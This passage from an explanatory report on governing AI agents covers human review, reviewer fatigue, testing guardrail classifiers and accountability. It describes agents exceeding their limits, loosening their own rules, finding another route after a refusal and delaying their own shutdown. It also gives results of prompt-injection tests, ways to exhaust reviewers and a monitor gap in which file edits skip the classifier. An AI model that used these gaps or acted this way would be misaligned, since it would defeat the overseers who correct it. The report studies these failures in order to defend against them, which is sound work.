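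The task was easier than Anthropic's because the prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had reason to expect it. The two rates also measure different things. Of 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many would welcome.

In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and escalated ten of them, including all seven that overreached. The participants blocked 53.9 percent of those seven and approved the rest. If a check escalates a share s of harmful actions and the reviewer refuses a share d of those, together they stop s × d. Here s was 1, so the result depended on the participants' decisions. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten didn't improve those decisions, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

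A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" 81 percent of the time. They therefore had to make most decisions during the day, and they blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach. Yan recruited some of this group after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison a little. A company can make the same mistake by escalating every "significant" payment, which postpones the decision about what the agent may do.

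### How many reviewers a company needs

The number of reviewers depends on how many cases arrive and how long each one takes:

People needed = agents × escalations per agent-hour × hours per review ÷ usable share of working time

Suppose a company has 100 agents that each escalate four cases an hour. If a review takes three minutes (0.05 hours) and reviewers can spend 70 percent of their working time on reviews, the company needs 100 × 4 × 0.05 ÷ 0.7, or about 29 reviewers. If the agents work day and night, it needs about 120, because a week has 168 hours and an employee works about 40 of them.

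The formula uses averages, but cases arrive in clusters. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, treats escalations as a queue. Five reviewers who take three minutes per case can handle at most 100 cases an hour. In the standard queue model, the average wait is about 45 seconds when 70 cases arrive an hour, but more than ten minutes when 95 do. At 70 cases an hour, reviewers are busy 70 percent of the time, and some of the other 30 percent has to stay free because cases will pile up if meetings fill it.

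The wait for review matters most for actions that become harder to undo with time. If a supplier accepts cancellations for an hour and the review takes two, the director can't prevent the loss. *SARC* lists four remedies, which are more staff, a narrower escalation rule, an outright ban on that kind of action, or refusal by default.

### Two to five people for 50 to 100 agents

McKinsey says that a team of two to five people "can already supervise" 50 to 100 specialised agents running a process such as closing the books. With three-minute reviews and 70 percent usable time, such teams could cover the following:

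| People | Agents | Escalations per agent-hour | Time between escalations from one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 1.4 | 43 minutes |
| 5 | 100 | 0.7 | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| 2 | 50 | 0.56 | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 2 | 100 | 0.28 | 3 hours 34 minutes |

An agent that takes 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day averages 125 an hour. Five people can supervise 100 such agents only if no more than about one action in 180 reaches a person. The guardrail agent in the earlier example flagged 2.9 percent of actions, and reviewing that many would require 26 people. If three actions in 10,000 ended with a question to a person, as in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, one reviewer could answer them all and have time left over.

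McKinsey's ratio is therefore possible, but it means little without an escalation rate, which McKinsey doesn't publish. It also doesn't publish the time per review or the number of errors its teams missed. Those teams own the whole process, so they have other work besides reviews. If they could spend only 35 percent of their time on reviews, every escalation rate in the table would halve. A company can also reach the ratio by escalating too few cases.

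### The dispute over adding a reviewer

Anthropic and McKinsey both expect automatic checks to free people for the decisions that matter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) supports this by arguing that, with a fixed number of reviewers, reviewing everything leaves less scrutiny for each case. Its author hasn't measured reviewers' time, the depth of their reviews or the defects they miss, and calls the benefit "a design claim rather than a demonstrated result".

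The most detailed case against relying on that remaining person comes from Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society. They aren't against human oversight, which they say agents will always need. The fallacy, in their account, is to treat oversight as a matter of placement, as if inserting a person into a workflow made the system accountable. Their argument runs as follows:

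1. Someone who gives an agent a goal also hands over the judgment about how to reach it. Errors can enter when the agent turns the goal into a plan and again when it carries out the plan.
2. To intervene in time, a person needs adequate knowledge of the agent's abilities and limits, a sufficient view of its work, and meaningful control over what it does.
3. Companies that build agents tend to provide pause buttons and approval prompts, because these are easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.
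4. A person can therefore be in the loop formally without being able to supervise anything. The companies that build and deploy agents have to create the missing conditions, since users can't do so alone.

Passi and Singh add that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq calls it a predictable response to real reliability and says training memos won't cure it. If an agent is right 99.7 percent of the time and the director reviews 20 payments a day, she sees a bad one about once every 17 working days. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" to cover automation bias, decision fatigue, disengagement and loss of skill, and warns that it can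 set in long before a failure reveals it.

The evidence in *The Oversight Fallacy* comes mainly from a computational biology laboratory whose staff test agents on research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly's data when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but by chance its answer fell within the accepted range. The lead researcher found the error only when the team examined how the agent had worked.

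Such an examination takes time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 29 minutes. If each escalation required that much reading, the company with 100 agents would need 275 reviewers instead of 29.

This fieldwork covers one team and doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors or compare reviewers with an automatic check. The fruit fly case also partly supports human review, because the automated scoring passed the result and an expert with enough time found the fault. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a separate preprint, similarly argues that human oversight remains a necessary safeguard, but that the EU's AI Act makes doubtful assumptions about human judgment and what reviewers can know.

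Neither side argues that a person should approve everything. Anthropic's results are good evidence that a classifier is better than a hurried person at spotting obviously dangerous commands. They don't show that people spend the time they save on more important decisions, or make those decisions well. Passi and Singh explain why a prompt may leave a person unable to judge, but their cases don't suggest that more prompts would help. The two sides still disagree about whether a company can claim to be in control because a person makes the last few decisions, and the answer depends on what the company does to improve those decisions.

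### Fewer decisions

Selecting cases helps if it spares reviewers' attention without leaving out too many dangerous ones. Suppose one of 100 actions is dangerous, and its position is random. The director reviews all 100. Roughly like Anthropic's testers, she catches dangerous actions 17 percent of the time in the first 50 and 5 percent after that, so her chance of catching this one is 11 percent. If a check instead sends her 20 actions and is 90 percent likely to include the dangerous one, her chance is about 15 percent (0.9 × 0.17). With these numbers, selection helps as long as the check is more than about 65 percent likely to include the dangerous action.

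Turan simulated the same trade-off on a larger scale. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews. Each review beyond that number lowered reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25 reviews, escalating every action let through 57 percent of the dangerous ones, while escalating 64 percent of actions let through 42 percent. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire and that the study involved no human participants.

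An attacker can also tire reviewers on purpose. In the simulation, when the guard escalated most routine actions, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones was approved 40 percent of the time. A fraudster could try this on the factory by sending dozens of odd but valid invoices before the false one. Limiting how many invoices from each supplier can reach the director would make that harder.

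### Better-prepared decisions

In the first example, the director's chance of catching the dangerous action was poor even with only 20 cases, so each decision also has to be better. Many prompts lack the information a reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it might ask permission to run a setup script without showing what the script would do to the user's files.

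Hossain and colleagues tested better prompts on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four screens to decide on 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice lines, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the breach is visible only in the file's history.

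| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary itself may have added nothing, since its adjusted effect compared with the full log ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. The summary also didn't help with breaches that depended on a chain of steps, where volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers were probably more alert than a director who sees one bad payment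 a month.

Better-prepared requests also take reviewers longer to decide. At the median speeds, a reviewer could decide about 221 requests an hour with the short description and 108 with the summary. If the same share of requests were harmful in both cases, a reviewer using the short description would stop about 20 percent more harmful requests per hour, assuming she could keep up the pace. A company that switches to summaries without reducing the number of requests will therefore need roughly twice as many reviewers, or will leave about half the requests unread.

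For the $48,000 payment, a good screen would show the planner's original request, the limit, the supplier's bank details and any recent change to them, and the critic's remaining objections. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the user could reverse the action. The facts should come from company records, not from the purchasing agent's summary.

### Testing and rotating reviewers

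A company can measure how well its reviewers catch false invoices by planting test cases, much as Anthropic did. It adds false invoices to the queue, makes sure that approving one moves no money, and counts how many the reviewers refuse. If a reviewer handles 112 cases a day and one in 100 is a test, the reviewer will see about 56 tests in 50 working days. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of those tests probably has a true catch rate between 70 and 90 percent.

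Tests with fake cases may keep reviewers alert, because bad cases no longer seem so rare, but reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes. If the company punishes misses, reviewers can protect themselves by refusing everything, so the company also has to count wrongly refused payments. The Mondaq commentary recommends also checking random samples from outside the normal queue and auditing for cases where the agent got the right answer for the wrong reason, as it did with the fruit flies.

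Rotation is harder to assess. The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's study suggests replacing reviewers before they tire, but Anthropic didn't test whether a break restores their attention. Even if it did, 17 percent would be a poor rate. The number of prompts also doesn't translate directly into a shift length, because the testers may have spent only seconds on each coding prompt, while 50 three-minute reviews take two and a half hours.

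Rotation also helps reviewers keep their skills. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI by practicing the work, which AI has now taken over. A buyer who hasn't negotiated with a supplier for two years may no longer notice an inflated price. The factory could have each reviewer handle some purchases from start to finish every month, though an agent could do this work more cheaply.

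### Authority to refuse

A reviewer who spots a problem must be able to act on it. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or contest a result, and to give those people time for it in their normal workload. The commentary on Mondaq adds that people should be expected to stop work when something looks slightly wrong, and that management should support them. If the factory judges its director by how quickly she clears the queue, every refusal counts against her. Someone also needs the authority to judge the whole problem, as Singh argued about the Hugging Face incident.

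A refusal also has to bind the agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way to the same result. If the director refuses the $48,000 payment, the guardrail agent should also stop any smaller payment against that invoice, whichever agent proposes it, until she changes her decision.

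## Testing the agents that do the checking

The director's refusal of the $48,000 payment takes effect only if the guardrail agent enforces it. A company therefore has to govern its supervisory agents as well, starting with a register entry that names each agent's owner and lists its permissions.

Those permissions tend to be wide. The factory's compliance agent can read contracts, bank details and other agents' logs, and its guardrail agent can halt every payment. Neither needs the power to make a payment or edit the log.

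A faulty checker also does more damage than a faulty working agent, because it can let through harmful actions from any agent it covers. At the company with 200,000 actions a day, the check already misses 200 harmful ones. An update that doubled the miss rate would let through another 200 a day.

### How a checker's behaviour changes

Small changes to a checker's instructions can have large effects. Anthropic says that the fast filter and the reasoning stage of Claude Code's classifier differ only in their final instruction, yet their error rates are very different.

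A new model can change the verdicts too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions that graded essays. Grading severity changed in all five pairs, in no consistent direction. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. After one upgrade, to a Mistral model, the average score rose slightly, but some 93 percent of the scores had the same value, and 59 percent of the proposals selected as the top 30 percent changed. These studies didn't test guardrails, but many guardrails run on the same kinds of model.

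Suppliers may also change a model without changing its name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, used as an evaluator, strongly influenced other agents' choices in May 2026. In June, none of the eight repeat runs showed this influence, although the model's dated name was the same. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update, which outsiders can't confirm. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next, but ordinary variation in a model's output could explain a single failure.

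A checker's working conditions change when the agents it monitors get new tools or new kinds of work. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) therefore advises security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic, even if the detector did well on a public benchmark.

A test that accounts for all this has five steps: collecting cases, setting acceptable error rates, holding some cases back, running the checker silently alongside the existing controls, and repeating the test after every change.

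### Collecting real and planted cases

Real cases come from the action log and past incidents. Anthropic took its 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Such cases are realistic, but they leave out harm that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be more likely to miss. Planted cases can cover rare events, such as a forged invoice from a long-standing supplier.

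Each dangerous test case should be paired with a nearly identical harmless one. Otherwise a checker can score well by blocking anything that looks unusual. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 such pairs for coding agents. Both cases in a pair had the same request, files and command, but in the dangerous one, the program that the command started would destroy a protected file. Checkers that read only the text tended to block both cases or neither.

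The team's own checker, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox, examines its effects and undoes them if they are unacceptable. Harm occurred in 7.8 percent of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3 percent with each of six other systems. Caper blocked 1.0 percent of the harmless twin tasks. Wu and colleagues designed both the checker and the test, and ran each task once. They also ran Claude Code's auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so their result for auto mode doesn't measure the version Anthropic sells.

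To test the checker, the factory could use two $18,000 invoices that are identical except that, for one, the supplier's bank account changed yesterday and nobody confirmed the change. People should label the test cases using a written rule before the checker sees them.

### Setting acceptable error rates

A company that waits for the results before choosing its limits will be tempted to accept whatever the checker achieved. Suppose the factory expects 20 bad payments a year, averaging $10,000, and can tolerate losing $20,000. The highest acceptable miss rate is:

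$20,000 ÷ (20 × $10,000) = 10%

The limit on false alarms depends on how much time people have to examine them. If the guardrail agent checks 1,000 harmless payments a month and the director can examine 20 false alarms in that time, the limit is 2 percent.

### Keeping a held-out set

Engineers who adjust a checker until it passes a set of cases can no longer use that set to predict how the checker will handle new cases. They need a second set that they never use for adjustments.

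Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the ones that succeeded. Anthropic used these to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence that the repairs also work on attacks that weren't used to make them. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, but that figure covers both sets of attacks, including those used to make the repairs.

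Apollo's work is an example of adversarial testing, in which specialists look for harmful actions that a checker will allow. Adversarial testing is good at finding weaknesses, but it can't show how often they matter in daily work because the testers choose the cases.

A held-out set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If a company tests ten versions of a checker on the same set and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck, so the company needs new cases for the final test.

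### Running the checker silently

In a silent or "shadow" run, the existing controls still make every decision, and the new checker only records what it would have done. Suppose the factory processes 10,000 payments this way, and the new checker would have blocked 60 that the existing controls allowed and allowed 15 that they blocked. People then examine all 75 disagreements.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail system with both shadow and active policies, warns that the rate of such disagreements isn't an error rate. The existing controls may be wrong, so somebody has to establish the right answer. Both systems may also be wrong about the same payment, so the factory should examine a random sample of the payments that both allowed.

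A silent run can't show how agents will react to a block. They may find a safer method, give up, or keep trying. The factory can learn this by first giving the checker real authority over a few agents.

### Repeating the test

After each change, the company runs the old and new versions on the same cases. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure, in which g is the outcome that each version chooses for a request x:

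D = the probability that g(old)(x) ≠ g(new)(x)

If 12 of 400 verdicts change, D is 3 percent. D doesn't measure whether the changes are improvements, but the comparison identifies the 12 cases the company should read. The miss rate can stay the same even if the new version makes new mistakes, because it may catch five forged invoices that the old version missed and miss five that the old one caught. *RADE* recommends a fixed set of cases for such comparisons and a fresh set for new kinds of request.

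The company should also repeat the test on a schedule, because suppliers may update models without notice. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on fixed cases are enough to detect the main kinds of shift in a judge.

*Who Drifted* (2026) adds a fixed set of human-labeled cases to the checker's normal work. When the factory's compliance agent starts flagging more payments, a change in its verdicts on the fixed cases means the agent has changed. If those verdicts stay the same, the payments have probably changed instead.

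### Tracking errors in use

To estimate misses in daily work, somebody has to look at actions that the checker allowed. An AI judge can read far more of them than a person can, but its own errors distort the result. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends correcting the judge with a smaller set of human labels. In its simplest form:

Corrected rate = judge's rate on all cases − (judge's rate − human rate on the labelled cases)

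Suppose the judge marks 60 of 1,000 allowed payments as harmful, or 6 percent. In a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 payments, the judge marks 14 (7 percent) and a person marks 9 (4.5 percent). The judge's rate in the sample is 2.5 points higher than the person's, so the corrected estimate is 6 − 2.5, or 3.5 percent. This correction is needed even when the judge and people agree closely. Arawjo shows how a judge with "substantial agreement" could produce a convincing but false finding.

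### What small tests can prove

The nine misses among Anthropic's 52 cases give a miss rate of 17 percent, but another 52 cases might easily have produced five misses or 14. A 95 percent confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval for small tests. With observed rate p, n cases and z = 1.96, it is:

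[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For nine misses in 52, this gives a miss rate of 9 to 30 percent, so the classifier could meet the factory's 10 percent limit or miss nearly a third of overeager actions.

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails badly when a test finds no misses. It gives an interval of exactly zero to zero, as if the test had proved the checker perfect. A better method asks how high the true miss rate could be before a clean result became unlikely. If each case has a probability p of failing, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 percent gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n:

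| Independent cases, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 720 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The factory's checker must catch 29 out of 29 dangerous cases, 45 out of 46, or 59 out of 61 to show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 10 percent of them.

### No successful attacks in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned a larger test from Trajectory Labs, an outside company, which tried to mislead agents by planting instructions in material the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If those attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4 percent.

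But Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times. A model that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again, so the repeats add less information than new scenarios would. The formula that reduced nine AI judges to about two also works here. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of r between them:

Effective number of cases = 720 ÷ (1 + 9r)

If r is 0.5, the test is equivalent to 131 independent cases, and the upper bound is about 2.3 percent. If every repeat gives the same result, only the 72 scenarios count, and the bound is about 4 percent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends wider error bars for grouped cases like these, but its method relies on variation in the results, so it can't help when there are no failures.

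The test also provides little evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted almost all of the attacks without it. Only 0.09 percent succeeded without auto mode. A checker's effect is clearer in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review. Anthropic notes that the test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser products, and that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

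### The 81 percent miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first independent evaluation of auto mode. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, wrote 128 requests for routine administrative work, such as cancelling computing jobs, deleting old files and restarting services. The requests varied in how vague they were, how many items they covered and how much was at stake.

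In one test, the agent is told to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that holds other jobs with similar names. A fixed rule defines which jobs the agent may touch, based on the ticket, the owner and the environment. An action that affects any other job counts as unsafe.

The agents attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of them unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0 percent. The interval around that rate is 73.8 to 87.4 percent, which accounts for several actions coming from one request. Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions, or 19.8 percent.

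Part of the problem was that the classifier didn't check every action. In 93 cases the agent edited a file inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. These files controlled jobs and stored data, and all 51 unsafe edits went through. Of the 91 unsafe actions the classifier did examine, it missed 64, or 70.3 percent. It doesn't see the results of the agent's tools, so it had no direct way to look up who owned a job.

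The test setup may have inflated the miss rate. Agents often edited files because they couldn't find the usual command. One task, deleting old files, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task, the miss rate is still 37 out of 58, or 64 percent. Claude Opus used the rule to label each action, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would lower the miss rate only to 79.6 percent. The test used one model, ran each request once and dates from April 2026, before several changes to auto mode.

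Anthropic's 17 percent comes from harm that people noticed in ordinary coding work. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. The two figures help with different decisions, as do those from the commissioned tests:

| Test | Result | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed | Whether to use auto mode for coding like Anthropic's |
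| Ji and colleagues, 142 unsafe actions | 81% missed | Whether to give an agent vague requests when the wrong target looks like the right one |
| Trajectory Labs, 72 scenarios run ten times | No successful attacks | Whether a Claude agent in auto mode can read untrusted pages |
| Apollo Research, synthetic attacks | 7% missed after repairs | Whether Anthropic's repairs work on new attacks |

None of these tests covers purchasing. The stress test comes closest to a case where the planner tells the purchasing agent to "cancel the old bearing orders". The factory can reduce the risk of cancelling the wrong orders by requiring order numbers and having ordinary software check who placed each order.

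### Built-in or independent checkers

A checker that comes with the agent is easier to start using and often has better access. For example, Claude Code can show its classifier whether a code repository is public or private before the agent sends anything there. An outside product needs a connection to the agent, and the agent's supplier decides what that connection reveals. Wu and colleagues were still able to run Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, using a hook, a point where the product lets other software intervene.

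Built-in checkers usually cover only one supplier's agents. Gartner argues in its guide to guardian agents that companies will need an independent layer across all their platforms, according to an article in The Hacker News. Such a layer is often a gateway, which checks only the traffic that passes through it. Gartner also says that most guardian agent deployments are still prototypes or pilots.

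The built-in option costs less. In August, Anthropic stopped charging users on several plans for the classifier's computing. An independent checker needs a licence and has to be connected, and it also adds another delay before each action.

Agent suppliers and independent sellers of checkers both have conflicts of interest. Suppliers want customers to let their agents work without interruption, and Anthropic advertises that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. Orchid Security, which contributed the article in The Hacker News, sells products in the independent market. An independent checker may also run on the same model as the agent and make the same mistakes.

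For most companies it makes sense to use the built-in checker, put fixed limits on payments in a system they control, and do the testing themselves. The testing needn't be expensive. Ji and colleagues paid $16.09 in model use to run all 128 requests, although writing and labelling the cases took much more work.

### Who may change the rules

Someone who wants a payment to go through shouldn't be able to loosen the rule that stops it. At the factory, the purchasing department can propose a rule change, but a risk officer outside the department approves it and an engineer installs it. The agents and their developers have no permission to edit the rules. Anyone on duty may tighten a rule in an emergency, but loosening one always requires approval and a new test.

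In Claude Code, Anthropic and its customers divide this authority. Anthropic writes the fixed instructions for reading commands and judging consent. Customers can choose which systems count as trusted, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. Administrators can turn auto mode off for the whole organisation. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a settings file inside a project can't turn auto mode on. This matters because many people, and sometimes agents, can edit a project's files.

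A customer still can't approve changes to the parts that Anthropic controls, but it can ask for notice of new versions and run its fixed cases when one arrives. The log should record which version of the rules produced each decision, as Persona Guardrail's does, so the customer can find every payment that a faulty version allowed.

### When the checker fails

If a checker stops responding, the system should normally fail closed, blocking any action that hasn't been checked, but some tools ask people to decide instead. Claude Code, for example, starts the session with manual approval when auto mode isn't available. This works for one programmer but not for a company whose agents take 200,000 actions a day. That company needs a list of low-risk work that agents may continue under fixed rules, and has to pause the rest.

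A checker that keeps running but gives wrong answers is harder to deal with, because work continues. When a scheduled test exposes the fault, the company should restore the last version that passed and recheck the actions that the faulty one allowed. There could be 1.4 million of these if the company tests weekly, or 200,000 if it tests daily. The repaired checker can do the rechecking, starting with payments that the bank can still recall.

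## Who answers for what agents do

Suppose the recheck finds that the faulty guardrail agent allowed an $18,000 payment on a forged invoice, and the bank can no longer recall the money. The purchasing agent made the payment and the guardrail agent should have stopped it, but neither can repay the factory or settle with the supplier whose name the fraudster used.

### Task, oversight, accountability and liability

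The word "responsible" can refer to four different relationships to an action:

| Relationship | Meaning | For the forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Choosing and carrying out the steps | Purchasing agent |
| Oversight | Checking the work and stopping it if necessary | Guardrail agent |
| Accountability | Explaining what happened, correcting it and bearing the consequences | Purchasing director |
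| Legal liability | Owing compensation or facing a penalty under the law | The company |

The purchasing director never saw the $18,000 payment because it was below the agent's $25,000 limit. As the agent's named owner, she is still accountable for it and has to explain why the agent could pay into an unconfirmed bank account. If the real supplier delivered the goods, the company probably still owes that supplier $18,000, even if no employee did anything wrong.

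An agent can do a task, oversee one or write an explanation of what happened, although investigators have to check the explanation. But it owns nothing, so nobody can make it pay damages. Dismissing it doesn't work either, because the company can start an identical copy a minute later. Retraining may improve its behaviour, but doesn't compensate a supplier that lost money because of the agent.

A company can be held liable for what its software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

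The law could change to make agents themselves liable. Companies aren't human either, but they can own property, so a court can order them to pay. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed considering a similar status, "electronic persons", for the most sophisticated robots. An agent with that status and its own insured fund could compensate people it harmed. However, the money would still come from the company that set up the fund, and the company could limit its losses by putting very little into it.

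### What an accountable person needs

The purchasing director can answer for the agent only if she has information, time, competence and the power to stop it.

She needs access to the register and the action log, and notice before anyone changes the agent's model, tools or limits. She also needs time in her working hours to read these records and review the payments that reach her for approval. She must know enough about purchasing to recognise an odd order, and enough about the agent to know how it usually fails. She must be able to revoke the agent's credentials without asking a manager whose targets depend on keeping it running.

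The factory can test all this with a drill. Once a quarter, the risk officer picks a payment from the previous week and gives the director a day to explain who requested it, which checks ran and why the payment passed them. The risk officer then asks her to stop the agent. If stopping it takes two hours and the agent performs 125 actions an hour, it will perform another 250 before it stops.

Naming one person matters because an agent usually involves several teams. Joshi and colleagues describe a pattern in financial services in which the product team owns the model, engineering owns the infrastructure and compliance owns the policy. When someone challenges a decision, no team can reconstruct who authorised it.

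The director can't do all of those teams' jobs, so the company has to separate her responsibilities from theirs. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the supplier should answer for the change, and she should answer for whether the scheduled tests ran. If engineering ignores her request to remove a permission, the head of engineering should explain why.

### Decisions that should stay with people

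Some decisions should stay with people even if agents prepare most of the work. At the factory, the company could divide them like this:

| Decision | Who decides | What agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and acceptable risk | Chief executive, advised by the finance director | Estimate the cost of each option |
| Rules that checkers enforce | Risk officer | Draft rules and test them |
| Exceptions to the rules | Purchasing director, within limits set by the risk officer | Collect the evidence |
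| Irreversible acts | Purchasing director for payments, head of IT for deletions | Prepare the act and delay it |
| Shutdown and restart | Duty manager for stopping, risk officer for restarting | Pause an agent automatically |
| Answering those harmed | Purchasing director first, then the chief executive | Find who was affected and draft a reply |

**Goals and acceptable risk.** The factory decided earlier that it could tolerate losing $20,000 a year to bad payments. An agent could calculate that raising the limit to $50,000 would save a reviewer's salary, but the calculation can't settle whether the company should accept more fraud to save that money. The choice also affects suppliers, who wait longer for payment when checks are strict. A person whom the owners can question and replace should make it.

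An agent that can edit its own limits can loosen them instead of following them. Having a separate agent edit them removes the obvious conflict of interest, but that agent can still misread the law, as in the earlier example of a cash-reporting rule that also covered bank transfers. Human approval takes time, but only loosening a rule has to wait for it, because anyone on duty can already tighten a rule in an emergency.

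Suppose a production line is about to stop, and the only firm with the right bearing isn't an approved supplier. The rule against unapproved suppliers is sensible, but following it here could cost more than the fraud it prevents. The director can weigh the two and take responsibility for making an exception. The case for leaving exceptions to her weakens when they become routine. If she approves the same kind 20 times, the risk officer should consider writing a new rule that allows them without her approval.

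**Irreversible acts.** Nobody can correct these acts later, so someone with authority should decide whether the benefit justifies the risk. This is a better reason to require a person's approval than catching mistakes. Anthropic's testers refused few dangerous commands, so approval may catch fewer mistakes than the company expects. It is often better still to make the act reversible. IT can hide deleted supplier records for 30 days before erasing them, and the bank can hold the first payment to a new account overnight. With these delays, an agent can act alone more often.

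**Shutdown.** Stopping the purchasing agent should be easy, because stopping it by mistake might delay some invoices, while failing to stop it could empty an account. Other agents can stop it too. Restarting is different, because someone has to judge whether the cause is gone, and OpenAI's staff misjudged this before the Hugging Face incident. No agent should be able to delay its own shutdown. The factory also needs a plan for paying urgent invoices by hand, or the duty manager will hesitate to stop the agent.

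**Responding to those harmed.** Suppose the guardrail agent wrongly blocks payments to a small supplier for three weeks, and the supplier can't pay its staff. An agent can find the blocked invoices and pay fixed late fees. But the supplier may also want the company to admit fault or pay for a lost contract. For that, it needs to deal with someone who has the authority to agree. If the supplier disputes the company's answer, it should be able to reach a person who wasn't involved in the original decision.

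### The moral crumple zone

Naming an accountable person can also give a company someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this danger to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

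One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and early accounts emphasised their errors. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice doing so. They made serious mistakes, but the automation and their training had left them badly prepared.

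The purchasing director could end up in the same position. Suppose 300 payments a day reach her and each takes three minutes to check properly. That is 15 hours of work, so she approves most of them quickly, including one that is fraudulent. The log records her name beside the approval, but not that the company gave her twice as much work as she could do.

This is a good objection to naming a person and doing nothing else. The company can meet much of it by asking, before it blames the director, whether she could have known about the problem, had time to examine it and had the power to stop it. If she had no time, the manager who set her workload should answer for that. The market access rule similarly moves accountability upwards by requiring the broker's chief executive to certify the controls. The chief executive doesn't have to approve individual orders, but can pay for better controls,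 which the person watching the screen usually can't.

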